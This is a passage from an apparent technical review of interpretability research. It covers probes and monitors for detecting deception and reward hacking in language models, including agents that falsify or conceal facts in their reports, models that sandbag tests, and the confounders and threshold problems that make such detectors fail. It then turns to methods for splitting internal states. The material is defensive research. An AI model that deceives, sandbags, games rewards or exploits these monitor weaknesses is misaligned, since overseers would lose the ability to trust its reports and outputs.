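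The angle between the directions would also have been a poor predictor of their steering effects. Luikham took these vectors from the last token of the prompt, where the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarities of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission). The cosines come from layer 35 and the steering was at layers 19 to 32, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, inferring separate effects from a low cosine would be risky.

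### Detectors for one kind of deception

A lie detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random lie above a random honest reply. If a test set contains several kinds of lie and uses the same honest replies for all of them, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by the number of lies of that kind. A detector can therefore score well overall and still fail on one kind of lie.

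Many deception probes follow a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested in 2025. They inserted the same factual statement as the model's reply after two system prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two situations apart. The probe doesn't use the last five tokens of the statement, so it must detect the effect of the instruction rather than whether the statement turns out to be true. It did well on some tests of strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading, but sometimes flagged honest replies.

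Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, asked whether a single probe of this kind could cover deception in general. They wrote separate pairs of instructions for 16 types, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and trained a probe on each pair in Gemma 2 9B. They also tried 34 other ways of wording the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. Across ten test sets, the original probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose on separate validation data, reached only 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each test set raised the mean to 0.797. The gains were very uneven:

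| Test set | Original probe | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model persuades the user of something false about itself | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Model deliberately does badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Model contradicts a known fact under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

A score of 0.374 means the original probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation. It truthfully answers a question about faulty software, and the original probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classifies this reply correctly.

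The figure of 0.797 overstates how well the type-specific probes perform, because the researchers chose the best probe for each type using the same examples they scored it on. Even if all the probes were equally good, the top scorer would look better than average by chance. To check for this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each test set and scored all the probes on the other half. The same probe came first again 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. In another test, they generated new examples of each type. The matching probe beat the original probe for 12 of the 16 types, but ranked among the top three for only 8.

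Sixteen labels would also be too many, because the 16 probes formed four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeits. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, rose and fell together (an average correlation of 0.85). "Deception" seems too broad a label for these detectors, but a list of everyday kinds of deception doesn't match the divisions in the network either.

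The internal states contain enough information to separate the replies, so a lack of it doesn't explain the original probe's failures. When the researchers trained new probes on part of each test set, the probes scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of ten cases. Each of these probes could rely on peculiarities of its test set, so the scores don't show that a better general direction exists.

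### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Researchers usually train detectors on instructed lies, because the instruction provides the label, but companies want to catch lies that nobody asked for. Luikham trained probes in each setting and tested them in the other. The probes' balanced accuracy was as follows:

| Training data | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.893 |
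| Spontaneous lies | 0.980 | 0.934 |

The figure of 0.893, which makes the loss from instructed to spontaneous lies look modest, comes from the most favourable choice of token positions. The finer labels transferred much worse. A probe trained on instructed replies to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly classified 99.5 per cent of honest spontaneous replies, but only 39 per cent of omissions and 16 per cent of fabrications. When the probe was trained on spontaneous replies and tested on instructed ones, accuracy was at least 92 per cent for every class.

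Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect it also detects the more obvious traces of instructed deception. Another possible explanation is that a judge model labelled the spontaneous replies by their content, while the instructed replies were labelled according to the prompt. A probe trained on the instructed replies can succeed by detecting the instruction, which is absent when the model lies without being told to.

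Steering and detection also worked best at different tokens. Vectors from the last prompt token were the best for steering, but a probe for spontaneous deception at that token did little better than chance (0.530). Detection worked best on the tokens of the reply. A search for deception only where a probe could detect it would therefore have missed the best place to take a steering vector from. These results come from one model in artificial scenarios, and the judge agreed with a human on whether a reply contained fabrication or omission in 82 to 85 per cent of cases.

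### Detectors that rank lies below the truth

Some failures are much worse than a loss of accuracy. *Liars' Bench*, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, collects lies that models tell for different reasons and about different things. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on simpler lies and tested them on four of its data sets. These are the AUROCs of a logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at two depths in the network:

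| Lie | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads the user about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a question with a harmful purpose | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

On the last kind, the probe ranked a lie below an honest reply in about six cases out of seven. At the usual threshold and the shallower layer, it caught 91 per cent of lies of the first kind and 1 per cent of the last. If both kinds were tested against the same honest replies, a test set with 80 per cent of its lies from the first kind and the rest from the last would give an AUROC of about 0.64 at that layer, which would make the detector seem moderately useful. With only 20 per cent from the first kind, the AUROC would be 0.26, which is worse than chance.

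Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the network represents direct fabrications and denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. But the probe may partly detect harmful content and score it as deceptive. In the last data set, the lie is a harmless-sounding denial and the honest reply admits to dangerous knowledge, so such a probe would rate the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Under either one, reversing the probe's output would correct its results on this data set but make its results on the first one wrong.

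Combining the kinds of lie in training did not solve the problem. The researchers added fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or all three to the training data, and the full mixture was not the best choice for any of the four data sets. Omissions helped most with denials of dangerous knowledge at both depths, while the best choice for the first data set was exaggerations at the shallower layer and fabrications at the deeper one. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-27B, probing SAE features instead of the full internal states brought no clear gain either. The researchers tested only two depths and did not check whether the differences between training sets were statistically significant.

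### Role-play and hidden confounders

Role-play makes it harder to define a lie. A model playing a flat-earther, for example, may say something false that fits its character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant, whether or not it fits the character, because a user can be misled either way.

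The researchers collected 8,916 replies from three models playing 15 roles, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. For each question, they obtained a true answer from the default assistant and a false one from the character. Only the false answers followed a character's system prompt, so a detector could separate them from the true ones just by recognising that prompt. The researchers therefore built a second test that placed both answers after the same character prompt.

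A further test checks whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the detector has to compare the correct "(13)" with the incorrect "[11]". The results for Llama 3.3 70B include a probe from Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, which asks the model whether its last answer was a lie and reads the internal states at its reply:

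| Training contrast | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

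In the first column, all five probes look like good lie detectors. Two of the probes fall below chance when both answers follow the same character prompt. In the last column, each of the four earlier probes gives a much higher score to the false answer that follows the instruction. In ordinary training data, honest replies are usually also obedient, which leaves the same kind of empty cells as in the data on harmfulness and refusal.

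To fill the missing cells, the researchers added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, along with both the wrong and correct answers. The model assigned a much higher probability to the wrong answer, so these examples also separated truth from likelihood. The new probe's perfect score on the last test is unsurprising because its training data targeted that confusion. The improvement on role-play is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. The probe's AUROC on role-play was at least 0.900 for all three models.

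The three confounders that von Klinski and colleagues tested (likelihood, obedience and a character's beliefs) don't explain every failure. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Some other property must be causing that failure.

Cooney and colleagues' own results also depend on the type of lie. They tested two activation probes and two other detectors on 31 models that lied in response to prompts, and all four worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, which they verified in the models' written reasoning. Both activation probes did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning remained fairly accurate, at 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

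### The scholar of 1500

A truth probe can follow a model's answers closely without measuring anything that causes them. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41 to 89 per cent of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the role. Truth probes also scored these falsehoods closer to "true".

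Removing the truth directions from the internal states reduced the effect of the role by between 0 and 13 per cent. If the role changed the answer by changing what the network represents as true, the removal should have largely undone the effect. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh induced the role by light fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

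The truth probe is therefore like the barometer needle, which predicts the weather but doesn't change it. Ghosh is confident about the shift but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The network could still use a representation of truth that these directions miss, or hold copies of it that remain after the directions are removed.

These results are compatible with those of von Klinski and colleagues, whose probe still separated truth from falsehood during role-play, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. If a role raises the score of every falsehood from −2 to 1 and the score of every truth from 2 to 3, the AUROC is still perfect, but a detector that counts anything above zero as true now accepts all the falsehoods. A company that relied on a fixed threshold would therefore need to check both whether the probe ranks answers correctly and whether a role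 shifts its scores.

### What counts as deception

A detector's score also depends on the labels in its test set. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. It describes three problems with existing examples.

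First, deceptive behaviour may be just a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but it needn't have any idea of what they believe. A poker player bluffs to influence the opponent's beliefs, and would act differently if the bluff had a different effect on them. A language model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Telling the two cases apart requires experiments that vary what the model has reason to think its audience believes.

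Second, the model may be playing a part. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions ("My voice is steady and firm"), as if it were writing fiction. MASK labels the reply dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often named AI safety or machine learning researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

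Third, a prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even under questioning, whereas it readily dropped its roles from MASK. They think the Qwen prompt actually changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a lie detector that doesn't flag it is working correctly.

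The mixture formula shows how much such labels can distort an evaluation. Suppose that 80 per cent of the "deceptive" examples in a test set are role-play and 20 per cent are strategic deception. A detector that flags 95 per cent of the strategic deception and 5 per cent of the role-play would have a measured detection rate of only 23 per cent. A detector that flags 5 per cent of the strategic deception and 95 per cent of the role-play would have a rate of 77 per cent, so a researcher who relied on these rates would choose the second detector.

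Some of the original probe's errors on MASK may therefore be errors in the labels. But Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3, unlike the other models they asked, described many MASK prompts as plausible. Natarajan and colleagues studied Gemma 2, so it is unclear how much role-play distorts their results.

One way around these problems is to detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. This target is broader and easier, and strategic deception often involves such statements. But researchers would still need to know what the model believes in a given context, and whether lines spoken in a role count as falsehoods. Smith and colleagues add that correct labels would not guarantee a working detector, because the network may have no mechanism common to all deception. Similarly, a chess program that runs a separate search for each move can often play a certain kind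 of attack without representing that kind of attack anywhere. The researchers expect simpler forms of deception to have separate mechanisms too, but they don't rule out that detectors trained on simple cases will generalise.

### Narrow probes and broad monitors

Because kinds of deception differ, Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kind it is worried about, train a probe on that kind, and test it on matching examples. The organisation could also run several such probes side by side.

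In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) try this with AI agents that carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under various kinds of pressure. They compare each agent's report with the record of what it saw and did, so they don't have to judge its intent. A false claim counts as falsification, a missing fact that the agent should have disclosed counts as concealment, and an evasive description of a known problem counts as equivocation. They train a separate probe for each category.

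The mix of these types varies between models. Among the cases with an agreed type, 65 of 66 were falsification for GLM 5.3 FlashX, but only 44 of 58 were for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rest were concealment. A detector that caught 90 per cent of falsifications and 30 per cent of concealments would catch 89 per cent of the deceptive reports from GLM and 76 per cent of those from Sonnet, even though its detection rate for each type is the same for both models.

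The falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models, but its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold. It caught 18.9 per cent of the 37 deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per neutral turn, 56.8 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent, and all of them at 5 per cent. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, 15 per cent of honest runs of that length would have at least one at the 1 per cent rate, and 56 per cent would at the 5 per cent rate.

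Only two of the 39 deceptive runs in this test involved concealment or equivocation, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the probes for those types work. The probes also read the internal states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, so they can detect signs of falsification in the text but not a state in the agent that produced it.

*SynthDeception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes earlier work in which probes trained on a very large collection of deceptive examples detected deception and sabotage better than monitors that see only an agent's actions. This is consistent with the finding that mixed training data were never the best choice, because a probe trained on broad data can beat a monitor that sees only actions and still do worse than a probe trained on the relevant kind of lie.

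One broad label may be enough for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what the developers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks. The label covers quite different actions, such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

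Goodfire's researchers nevertheless found a single direction that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between average internal states on simple synthetic examples of code. The direction also responds strongly to ordinary text on related themes, such as a passage about computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests and another about an image-processing program that hid information it would need later. The researchers report that their probes work well on data they were not trained on and catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

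Merging these cases does little harm to a developer who wants to pause any run that involves cheating, who can treat them all alike. Merging matters more when the developer wants to fix the cause. The developer might repair the tests if the model exploits hidden tests, but would need new problems if it has memorised the solutions.

Even when a label suits the decision, the reliability of its alarms depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of reward hacking and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of honest runs. If half of all runs involve hacking, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only 1 per cent do, the figure drops to 15 per cent. The agent's environment also matters. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studies agents in a simulated household and a simulated web shop, using models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. The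 models also hacked rewards when acting as agents, especially where the environment let them score without doing the task. The paper concludes that activation scores alone are not enough to prevent this, and combines them with the model's uncertainty about each token and information about the decision the model faces.

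## Methods for separating states that share a label

Methods for separating states that share a label differ in what they compare. They may compare what follows each state, what an ablation does in different contexts, which earlier neurons activate a unit, or how well the states fit a candidate algorithm. Two methods can therefore group the states under one label differently without either being wrong.

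### Splitting groups with counterexamples

Under the predictive test, two states may share a label until some continuation separates them. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) turned this idea into a procedure for recurrent networks, which carry a single state vector from token to token. The procedure takes a trained network that accepts or rejects strings, the list of possible symbols, one accepted string and one rejected string. It returns a finite automaton that imitates the network.

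The procedure maintains two descriptions of the network. One is a candidate automaton built by L*, a learning algorithm published by Angluin in 1987 that queries the network for its classification of chosen strings. The other is a partition of the network's state vectors into groups. When the two descriptions conflict on a string, the procedure runs that string through the network to determine which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the partition is wrong, one of its groups contains vectors that lead to different classifications, and the procedure splits that group.

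Take the binary multiples of three again, now as a task that a network has learned, with the empty string counting as zero. Its verdicts on three short strings are as follows:

| String | Verdict | Verdict after adding a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty (zero) | accept | reject (one) |
| 1 (one) | reject | accept (three) |
| 10 (two) | reject | reject (five) |

L* begins with only the first column of verdicts, so it assigns "1" and "10" to the same state. The resulting two-state automaton accepts every string with an even number of 1s. This rule is right for all strings of one or two digits. The shortest counterexample is "101" (five), which has two 1s although the network rejects it. L* then adds the second column of verdicts, which separates "1" from "10", and after a few more queries it produces the correct three-state automaton.

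Finding the counterexample is the hard part. Suppose the partition has two groups, one for accepted strings and one for rejected strings. The procedure explores by adding symbols to strings, but it extends only the first string whose vector falls in each group. It extends "1" to "10" and "11", but it does not extend "10", because that string's vector falls in a group it has already explored. It therefore never reaches "101", finds no disagreement between the partition and the automaton, and accepts the wrong answer.

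To make such early stopping less likely, Weiss and colleagues start with a fine split that cuts the space of state vectors along ten dimensions at once. If "1" and "10" then fall into different groups, the search continues to "101" and finds the mistake. Each later split adds only one group and is based on strings that the network treats differently. For example, if L* has three states but one group still contains the vectors for both "1" and "10", the procedure appends a 1 to each string and finds that the network accepts "11" and rejects "101". It then trains a small classifier to separate the two vectors.

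Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven small standard test languages. In 54 further experiments with random languages, they recovered the exact target 36 times. They also studied networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can capture completely. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings and handled parentheses nested up to eight deep. Clustering the state vectors in advance, without counterexamples, did not produce a correct automaton for any depth, even with 100 clusters. The search for counterexamples also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training examples.

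The procedure fails when a network has learned something complicated. One network classified email addresses perfectly in training and testing, yet accepted "25.net". After about three minutes, its automaton had 134 states and agreed with the network on the training strings barely more often than chance. Agreement between the automaton and the partition doesn't prove that either matches the network, and one of the 54 experiments ended with a two-state automaton that fitted badly.

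Transformers add another difficulty because they do not carry a single state forward. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the correspondence between transformers and automata as functional rather than structural, so a transformer may compute what an automaton computes without having a distinct internal state for each of the automaton's states. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) adds that transformers can imitate automata with brittle shortcuts that use few layers. An automaton extracted from the verdicts alone would not reveal such a shortcut unless a counterexample made the shortcut fail.

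Recent work applies automata to behaviour instead. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) uses queries and counterexamples to learn the structure of robot tasks, and *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds automata from the recorded steps of language-model agents and uses them to predict failures. Automata built from traces can be useful monitors, but they group what agents do, so anything the behavioural categories merge stays merged in the automaton.

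### Grouping contexts by effect

An automaton describes a whole network, but researchers often have a narrower question, such as whether one feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) plays several roles. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, approach this with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They take one feature and up to 64 contexts in which it is active, and ablate it in each. The removal effect in context c is

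Δ(c) = φ_c(ĥ − fⱼdⱼ) − φ_c(ĥ)

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the internal state, fⱼ is the feature's activation and dⱼ is its decoder direction. The function φ_c runs the rest of the network in context c and returns a score for every possible next token. The runs with and without the feature both start from the reconstruction, so the difference between them comes from the feature and not from errors in the SAE. The ablation removes the same direction every time, but later layers may turn this into different output changes in different contexts.

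The analysis then sets aside the size of each effect and compares directions. Dividing each removal effect by its length gives a vector vᵢ of length one for each of the n contexts. The concentration score is the average similarity over all pairs of different contexts:

C = [Σ vᵢ·vₖ] / [n(n − 1)], summed over all i ≠ k

For ten contexts, some simple patterns give the following scores:

| Removal effects | C |
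|---|---|
| All ten in the same direction | 1 |
| Five in each of two perpendicular directions | 0.44 |
| Ten perpendicular directions | 0 |
| Five in each of two opposite directions | −0.11 |

Hoang and colleagues count a feature as having a single direction if C is at least 0.80. A lower C can have several causes, so they run further tests. The first checks whether the effects lie along one line but point in opposite directions.

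A mixture step then looks for separate clusters of directions. It fits models with one, two, three and four clusters, and chooses among them with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The researchers accept a split only if every cluster accounts for at least 10 per cent of the contexts and has a concentration of at least 0.70. The clusters must also stay much the same when the researchers refit them on 80 per cent of the contexts. Finally, splitting has to make the directions more concentrated:

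gain = Σ πᵣCᵣ − C ≥ 0.10

where πᵣ is the share of contexts in cluster r and Cᵣ is the concentration within it. In the example with two perpendicular directions, each cluster has a concentration of 1, so the gain is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. That feature would have two neat sub-roles, and a researcher could give each its own label.

If the mixture step finds no acceptable split, the last tests check whether the effects vary along only a few dimensions, such as the two dimensions of a plane. Effects that spread over many dimensions count as diffuse.

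Hoang and colleagues applied the analysis to three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. They distinguish two kinds of feature. Value-like features carry particular information, such as which country a city is in, and they found these by searching for the features they had to swap to change the country. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a phrase. To find these, they looked for features active on at least 90 per cent of the examples in one of four tasks: copying, matching words to labels, applying made-up rules and translating.

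The pointer-like features matter to the network's performance. Ablating nine of them in one SAE reduced accuracy on the word-matching task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. But their effects on the output had little common structure. The search produced 239 pointer-like features, counting a feature once for each task in which it appeared. The effects of 159 fitted none of the categories. Of the other 80, 74 had diffuse effects, three had effects along a single direction, three had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and none had effects that split into clusters.

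Value-like features had more structure, though seldom a single direction. The table covers features with at least eight usable contexts and leaves out 14 whose effects lay along one line in both directions:

| SAE | Features with enough evidence | Single direction | Separate clusters | A few dimensions | Diffuse | No category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 0 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
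| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 11 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 1 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

The mixture step accepted a split for only 12 of the 10,632 value-like features. It should have found many more if features typically merged two or three clearly distinct sub-roles, so dividing features into short lists of named sub-roles is unlikely to work well in general, at least when the roles concern effects on the next token. For the features whose effects vary within a few dimensions, describing how the effect changes with the context may make more sense than sorting contexts into types.

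A feature with diffuse effects can still have a clear role. A copying feature should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects will point in about as many directions as there are words to copy. One rule ("promote the word that came next last time") would predict all of them. Describing such a feature in terms of its context would help more than splitting it.

The analysis can also miss real sub-roles. It never fits more than four clusters, and it rejects any split that has a cluster with less than 10 per cent of the contexts. Each feature's contexts come from the task that the researchers used to select it. If that task used sentences about cities, the analysis would miss a different role that the feature played in computer code. Conversely, an accepted split may reflect two prompt templates rather than two roles. The experiments cover one layer of one small model,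 and they measure effects only at the output, where a change that was simple just after the ablation may have become diffuse.

### Grouping inputs by cause

A researcher can also divide a unit's role by what activates it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this for image classifiers. They assume that a neuron responds to unrelated things because several circuits pass through it, one for each thing. They take a neuron k and the 100 images that activate it most. For each image, they calculate how much every neuron i in the layer below contributes:

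Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Aᵢ and Aₖ are the two neurons' activations, and the derivative measures how quickly neuron k's activation changes with neuron i's. The researchers then sort the images by these contributions into a chosen number of clusters, usually two. They treat each cluster as a separate "virtual neuron" and assign a new image to the cluster with the nearest centre.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 × fur + 3 × grid, where "fur" and "grid" are neurons in the layer below. A third neuron there responds to grass but has no connection to this one:

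| Image | Fur | Grid | Grass | Neuron's activation | Contributions of fur, grid, grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Dog indoors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Garden maze | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0, 4.5, 0 |

The neuron's own activation barely distinguishes the images. Clustering by the activations in the layer below would group the image of the dog on the lawn with the image of the maze, because both contain a lot of grass. Clustering by contributions groups the two dog images together, because grass doesn't affect the neuron's activation.

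In ResNet classifiers, the method separated hairy dogs from mazes in one neuron and lipstick from wild boar in another. Dreyer and colleagues compared it with other methods by measuring the similarity of image patches with CLIP, a separate model that places similar images close together. Patches within a virtual neuron were more alike than those in clusters based on the whole layer's activity. The method did almost as well as clustering the patches directly by their appearance.

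Visual similarity is a weak test of whether the network uses the clusters differently. The clustering algorithm always returns the number of clusters the researcher requests, so it would split a neuron that responds only to lines just as it would split one that responds to dogs and mazes. Dreyer and colleagues also look only one layer back, so two routes that differ in earlier layers but meet in that layer would look the same.

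Splitting a state by its causes, even correctly, may be useless for predicting its effects. The "John" neuron in Llama adds the same word whether the text concerns password cracking or the Gospel, so splitting its activations by cause would help detect password cracking but not predict the effect of an ablation. Later work on language models, such as that of Tigges and colleagues, accounts for both causes and effects.

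### Matching states to candidate algorithms

Clusters of effects or causes still need to be interpreted. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by starting from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) use it to study a version of GPT-2 small that they trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10.

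One candidate algorithm first computes P = X + Y and then adds Z. If the network works this way, the label "P = 6" can cover the states for both 4 + 2 and 1 + 5, because the rest of the computation depends only on the sum. To test this, the researchers take two inputs, such as 4 + 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 + 7, and replace P in the first computation with P from the second. This changes P from 6 to 12, so under this algorithm the answer should be 12 + 8 = 20.

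The researchers then try to make the same change inside the network. Let h₁ and h₂ be the network's states at one layer for the two inputs, including all token positions. They replace h₁ with

h₁ + Rᵀ(Rh₂ − Rh₁)

The k rows of the matrix R are perpendicular and have length one. Multiplying a state by R gives k numbers, and multiplying the difference between two states' numbers by Rᵀ gives the change to add to one of them. This replaces a k-dimensional part of that state with the same part of the other and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the network, so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer. The search returns this part of the state and its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

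The search can test only algorithms that somebody has proposed. This is less of a problem for simple arithmetic, where a researcher can list the plausible intermediate sums. The search also selects R for producing the right answers, so it may find a part of the state that works by pushing the network into states it doesn't normally enter.

In the first four layers, the researchers could locate X, Y and Z separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, only the full sum remained. In the layers between, each candidate was partly right. The most accurate were X + Y and Z alone, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine X and Y before it reaches Z.

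An accuracy of 70 per cent could mean that the algorithm describes the network exactly on most inputs and fails on the rest, or that it is misleading throughout. Pîslar and colleagues therefore allow different algorithms for different inputs, in what they call a combined causal model. For example, a network might have computed X + Y by layer 7 for some inputs while still storing the numbers separately for others.

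To group the inputs, the researchers test each candidate on every pair. A pair scores 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one and 0 if it fails in both. For each candidate, they rank the inputs by how well each one connects to the others, then add them to a group one at a time as long as the group's average score stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its candidate and repeat the process with the remaining inputs. Any inputs that fit no candidate are assigned to a trivial model that doesn't specify intermediate steps.

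In an illustration with eight inputs, the better of two candidates has an average score of only 8/28, or 0.29, over all pairs. With a threshold of 0.4, that candidate's group contains five inputs with an average score of 0.45. The second candidate fits none of the remaining three, so the combined model explains five of the eight inputs.

For layer 7 of the arithmetic network, combining candidates explained more inputs than any single candidate when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the advantage disappeared. The researchers then trained GPT-2 small on logical expressions with two truth values, "and" or "or", and up to three negations, which gives 64 possible inputs. The network might evaluate the expression inside the brackets first, or it might use De Morgan's laws to move the outer negation inwards. The results for layer 10, with the requirement that every swap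 within a group succeed, were as follows:

| Candidates for layer 10 | Inputs explained |
|---|---|
| Each candidate alone | About half or fewer |
| First truth value, or the negation before it, combined with the result of applying one to the other | 75% |
| The negation before the first truth value, combined with an intermediate step from De Morgan's laws | 88% |

A single label for this layer would therefore merge inputs on which the network seems to have reached different stages. But part of the improvement follows from the method. Pîslar and colleagues start with the largest group that any single candidate can explain and only add to it, so a combination can't explain fewer inputs than its best member. They also use the same swaps to form the groups and to compute the score, and they don't count swaps between inputs in different groups.

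The method also lists the inputs in each group but gives no rule for sorting new ones. This doesn't matter for 64 logical expressions, because the researchers can test them all. For ordinary text, someone would have to find out what the inputs in a group have in common before using the groups for prediction. Testing every pair would also be impractical, since the 1,000 sums already give 499,500 pairs, each with two swaps, for every candidate.

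### Tracing what feeds a probe

When the label comes from a probe, researchers can ask which features produced the probe's score on a particular prompt. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use a method called Concept-Targeted Attribution for this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They take a probe direction θ from the difference between two class averages, then compute the score S = θ·h at the layer where the average score on positive examples rises most steeply.

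They then replace the network's multi-layer perceptrons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE except that its features can write to several later layers. They hold attention patterns and other nonlinear parts fixed at their values for that prompt, so each feature's influence on S is a sum of contributions along different paths. They keep the features that account for 80 per cent of the effect, which gives a graph of what led to the score. Earlier attribution graphs usually explained the next token.

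The difference matters when a network represents something it doesn't output. Suppose a prompt quotes an abusive message from a harassment report and then ends with "The platform". The network may predict the harmless word "removed", and a graph for that word may not show how the network recognised the abuse.

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe and another for the next token. They then ablated the features that appeared only in the probe graph, only in the output graph, or in both. The table gives the average probe score for Gemma-2-2B, with the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed in brackets:

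| Concept | Before ablation | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

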